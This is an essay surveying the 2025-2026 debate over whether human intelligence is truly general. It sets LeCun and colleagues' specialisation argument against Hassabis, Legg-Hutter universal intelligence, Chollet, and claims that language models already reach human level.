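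Salatiello suggests using the brain as a guide to which functions to separate. AlKhamissi and other colleagues (2026) have tried something like this by training the experts in a mixture-of-experts model to specialise as brain networks do. Han and colleagues report that the model reasoned as well as before and was easier to interpret and steer. That is a practical reason to copy the brain's divisions, whether or not a machine needs them to match human intelligence.

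## The argument that human intelligence is not general

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human intelligence is not general. On a podcast in December 2025, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" and said that people are highly specialised and that their generality is "simply an illusion". Engineers who take the human mind as their model usually assume that it is an example of general intelligence.

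Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, both men used chess as an example. LeCun said that people are terrible at chess because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 1.8 billion possible sequences of six moves, three for each player. Hassabis answered that it was amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

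LeCun and Hassabis could both be right about chess, because LeCun was talking about how well people play it and Hassabis about how many things people can learn to do.

### Carlsen and Moravec's paradox

LeCun set out his view at length in a paper with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, published in February 2026. They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that we adapt well only within that range. Our intelligence feels general to us, they say, because we can't see what we are missing. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

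Proponents of this argument also rely on Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could already do well at draughts and on intelligence tests, but couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing or moving about. Walking seems easy to us because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine it, whereas we have to learn chess with a brain that evolved for other purposes. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, quotes a passage in which Moravec compares human abilities to a landscape and the progress of computers to a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion and social skills on the peaks.

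The paradox shows that how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. It doesn't show that people can do only a narrow range of things. People can learn chess and algebra although evolution prepared them for neither, which is the kind of generality that impresses Hassabis. Carlsen's losses to computers don't show narrowness either. He can still play chess, just as today's chess programs can although none of them plays perfectly.

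### Universal intelligence

Universal intelligence has a precise definition, which Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, worked out with Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that an agent can act on and that gives it observations and rewards in return, such as a maze or a game. Their measure is

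Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to get in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
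- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's universal intelligence.

An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in an environment with a 10-bit description adds 0.9 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.0009, to its score. A perfect result in an environment with a 20-bit description adds less than 0.000001. Simple environments therefore count most toward the score. Legg and Hutter point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score because it can only play chess. A basic program that recorded which actions had brought rewards, and usually repeated the best one, would score higher.

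They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have observed. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because it comes from the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights do depend on the assumption that simplicity is a good guide to the truth. Nobody can prove this, but scientists assume it all the time.

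Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Under the definition, though, universal intelligence is still a matter of degree. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter designed, has the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. People score lower, and so will every machine anyone builds.

### Counting the tasks we can't do

Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. A function is a rule that gives an output for every input. Suppose someone decides whether to take the bus by asking whether it is raining, whether it is cold and whether they are late. Three yes-or-no questions have 2³ = 8 combinations of answers. A rule has to say "bus" or "no bus" for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. One is to take the bus whenever it rains,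 and another is to take it when at least two of the answers are yes. The number of rules grows extremely fast as we add questions.

| Yes-or-no inputs | Combinations | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

LeCun applies this to sight. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. If each fibre could only be on or off, there would be 2^1,000,000 combinations, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The number of possible rules for assigning yes or no to each combination would be 2 raised to the power of that number. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny proportion of these rules.

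The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to any physical system. A rule with no pattern for 47 yes-or-no inputs takes 2⁴⁷, or about 141 trillion, separate answers to write down. At one bit per connection, a brain with 100 trillion connections could store such a rule for at most 46 inputs, and a computer with a million times as much memory could store one for at most 66. We also lose little by missing the rules we can't learn, because nearly all of them are enormous lists of arbitrary answers.

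Another of LeCun's examples, which Yampolskiy quotes, is more persuasive. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected its fibres in a random but fixed order. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The shuffled signals would contain as much information as before, so a learner that made no assumptions about its input would learn from them equally well. Nobody has tried this, but he is probably right, because the visual cortex is organised to combine signals from neighbouring points.

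That organisation is useful because the parts of an object are usually next to each other. A simple neural network that connects every pixel to every unit in its next layer learns shuffled pictures as easily as normal ones, because its design contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. But it typically needs far more examples to learn normal pictures than a network designed to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. So specialising for the world we live in makes learning faster but makes us worse at tasks we never meet.

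### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Salatiello used to argue for building modules, is an exact version of this trade-off. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that any learning method, averaged over every possible set of yes-or-no questions, correctly answers 50% of the cases it hasn't seen.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a definition of AGI covering everything computable isn't feasible. But the no free lunch theorem doesn't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure, because the theorem averages over all problems equally and their measure gives more weight to simple environments.

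Real problems also have patterns, unlike nearly all the problems the theorem averages over. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the difference by how short a description of the data can be. Of all strings of ones and zeros of a given length, at most one in 1,024 has a description 11 or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real data usually have descriptions much shorter than the data themselves, because the world that produces them has regularities.

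Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a preference for simple patterns is useful across unrelated subjects. They arranged data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements as images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. These data have no spatial layout, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. GPT-3 and untrained networks both strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can solve a wide range of problems.

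This is compatible with Hassabis's position, since he had already granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns about.

### General without being universal

Hassabis's own account of generality has a different problem. He says that the design of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines. But the cheapest laptop could run any program if it had unlimited memory, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that reason. Running a supplied program is much easier than finding out which program a problem needs. Hassabis's condition is therefore too weak, but nothing could meet a standard of handling all possible functions.

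François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, takes a position between them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Scores on running, swimming and sit-ups would probably all correlate, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. Bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also climb Everest and play basketball, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. He thinks human minds are general in the same limited sense.

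One of his examples is finding routes. Given a small number of points on a map, people are very good at finding a short route through all of them. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple method that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks are the same type of mathematical problem, but only the first resembles something our ancestors had to do. Similarly, people are good at fitting flat shapes together, worse with solid ones, and almost helpless in four dimensions.

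Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over a particular range of tasks. A system can therefore be more or less general, and anyone who measures its intelligence has to specify the range. He recommends the range of tasks that matter to people, because he thinks it is the only one we can currently assess.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms. But in ordinary English, something can be general without covering every case. A general hospital, for example, treats most illnesses but sends some patients to specialist centres. Human intelligence could likewise be general without being universal. The objection works better against Descartes, who called reason a universal instrument.

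### What AGI should mean

Goldfeder and colleagues say that a definition of AGI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that no popular definition meets all three criteria. The definitions they reject include those of Hassabis, OpenAI, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who adapt a list of human mental abilities.

| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Source | Objection by Goldfeder and colleagues |
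|---|---|---|
| Matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Hendrycks and colleagues | Inconsistent, because such an adult isn't general |
| Can do nearly any cognitive task that people can | Hassabis | Inconsistent, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI | Inconsistent, because it covers only some tasks; also impossible to assess, because the list of tasks keeps growing |
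| Does a wide range of tasks at least as well as people | Morris and colleagues | Not feasible with finite resources |
| Achieves goals in a wide range of environments | Legg and Hutter | Not feasible with finite resources |

The charges of inconsistency all depend on taking "general" to mean "universal". We could avoid them by speaking of human-level AI, and Yampolskiy quotes LeCun as saying that human-level AI may exist. Generality matters most to people who prefer the term AGI. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that human-level intelligence has to be general. The objection about assessment is stronger, since nobody could test a machine on every job.

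Goldfeder and colleagues reply that terminology matters when it names the goal of a whole field. If researchers treat people as the model of general intelligence, they may aim only to imitate people and neglect useful tasks that people can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a different goal, *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system that reached it could learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills.

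Measuring how quickly a system learns avoids the need to test an endless list of skills, but examiners would still have to choose the new tasks and decide which are useful, and the paper doesn't define usefulness. The proposal is also more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because a system that could learn to outdo people at everything would soon meet Hassabis's definition and OpenAI's.

That fits awkwardly with their case for specialists. They argue that a system that concentrates its resources on one task will usually beat one that spreads them over many. Their main example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind built and trained to predict the shapes of proteins. Training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them. These are good reasons to use different specialists for different tasks. But a machine that can learn any human skill has to be a general learner, even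 if it then produces specialists.

### Objections to a single scale

Others use the same premise to deny that we can rank minds. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that people don't have general-purpose minds and that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for instance, can remember where it has hidden thousands of nuts. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also denies that there is such a thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, and emphasises that some abilities come at the expense of others. In one set of experiments, she and her colleagues showed people a machine that lit up when the right blocks were on it. Four-year-olds were better than adults at discovering the unusual rule that the machine needed two blocks together.

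Proponents of this argument are right that no single number captures everything a mind can do, even though people's scores on mental tests correlate. This doesn't prevent a machine from surpassing us, because a machine that was better than people in every mental ability would rank higher however we weighted those abilities.

In January 2026 the technology writer John Nosta claimed that our thinking is modular but that an autobiographical self holds it together. If so, engineers could reproduce every module and still not have a mind like ours. Evidence from amnesia counts against this claim, at least if the self depends on remembering one's life. After a motorcycle accident in 1981, a Canadian known as K.C. couldn't recall any event from his past. His general intelligence remained normal, he could still play chess, and in a 2007 study he did as well as other people on tests of understanding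 what others think. But he still knew facts about himself and his character, so Nosta could be right if the self requires only that kind of knowledge.

### The claim that AI is already at human level

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from human limitations. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, they argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they reason that no individual can do every cognitive task, so we can't require it of a machine. We still consider people intelligent even though we can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

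They compare the evidence to what we would accept for a person, at three levels:

1. Passing a Turing test, with basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people.
2. Expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields.
3. Superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific discoveries.

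They think that the leading models have reached the second level, and that we shouldn't require the third, since hardly any people reach it.

Their standard is fairer than the one Hassabis uses. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis, speaking at Davos in January 2026, required AGI to have all the cognitive abilities that people have, "and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. No individual person meets that standard, even though Hassabis says that human brains are extremely general.

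But Chen and colleagues' premise doesn't fully support their conclusion. The fact that each person lacks some abilities doesn't show that a machine can do without an ability that almost everybody has. One person can't draw and another can't do algebra, but nearly everyone remembers next week what they learned today. Language models with fixed weights don't do this without outside notes.

The patient H.M. lost this ability. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, so it would be wrong to call him unintelligent, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. A language model could similarly deserve to be called intelligent and still be unable to do many jobs without help. Chen and colleagues have a good case that models are intelligent, but a weaker one that they match people in learning.

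### No ceiling on AI

Yampolskiy argues that if people aren't universal, human ability doesn't mark the limit of what machines can do. He imagines a company that announces human-level AI, but the system can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. The company explains that most people can't either. Real machines aren't restricted to what people can do. For example, they can already estimate a person's age from a photograph of the retina.

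Yampolskiy defines a general agent as one that can learn anything that any other agent can learn. On this definition people aren't general, and AGI would be the same thing as superintelligence. He infers that the debate about how fast AI will go from AGI to superintelligence is over, and that the change will be abrupt. This doesn't follow, because engineers could build a machine that matched people years before one that met his definition, and the definition doesn't determine how long the gap would be.

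LeCun doesn't think human abilities are a limit for AI either. Quoted in *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he says that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". As one participant remarks, most people would call that AGI. Anyone who cites LeCun's remarks on specialisation as a reason to think AI will stay below human level has misunderstood him.

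### LeCun's doubts about language models

LeCun's scepticism about current AI has other grounds. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI. At Davos he said that these models have succeeded because "language is easy". He thinks a system that acts in the world needs a world model, meaning the ability to predict the consequences of its actions, and he doubts that training on text can provide one. He pointed to the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars.

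LeCun's alternative is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of its data, without human labels. Language models also learn this way, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, but LeCun's approach differs in what the system predicts. A model that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes computation on details such as the movement of individual leaves, so he wants it to predict a more abstract description of the scene.

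He also argues that errors build up as a language model writes. If each token has a probability *e* of being a mistake, and the model can never recover from one, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an average of one mistake per thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. But models can correct earlier mistakes, and reasoning models solve hard mathematical problems by writing long chains of steps. Their success is strong evidence that models can recover from many errors.

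The claim about the physical world has held up better, since robots still lag far behind chatbots, but it would be just as strong if human intelligence were fully general. Hassabis believes that people are general and said in January 2026 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, including better long-term memory and the ability to keep learning. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that by the middle of the year he thought AGI was possible within five years. By then LeCun was suggesting that language models weren't intelligent at all. His reason, that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, concerns how these systems learn.
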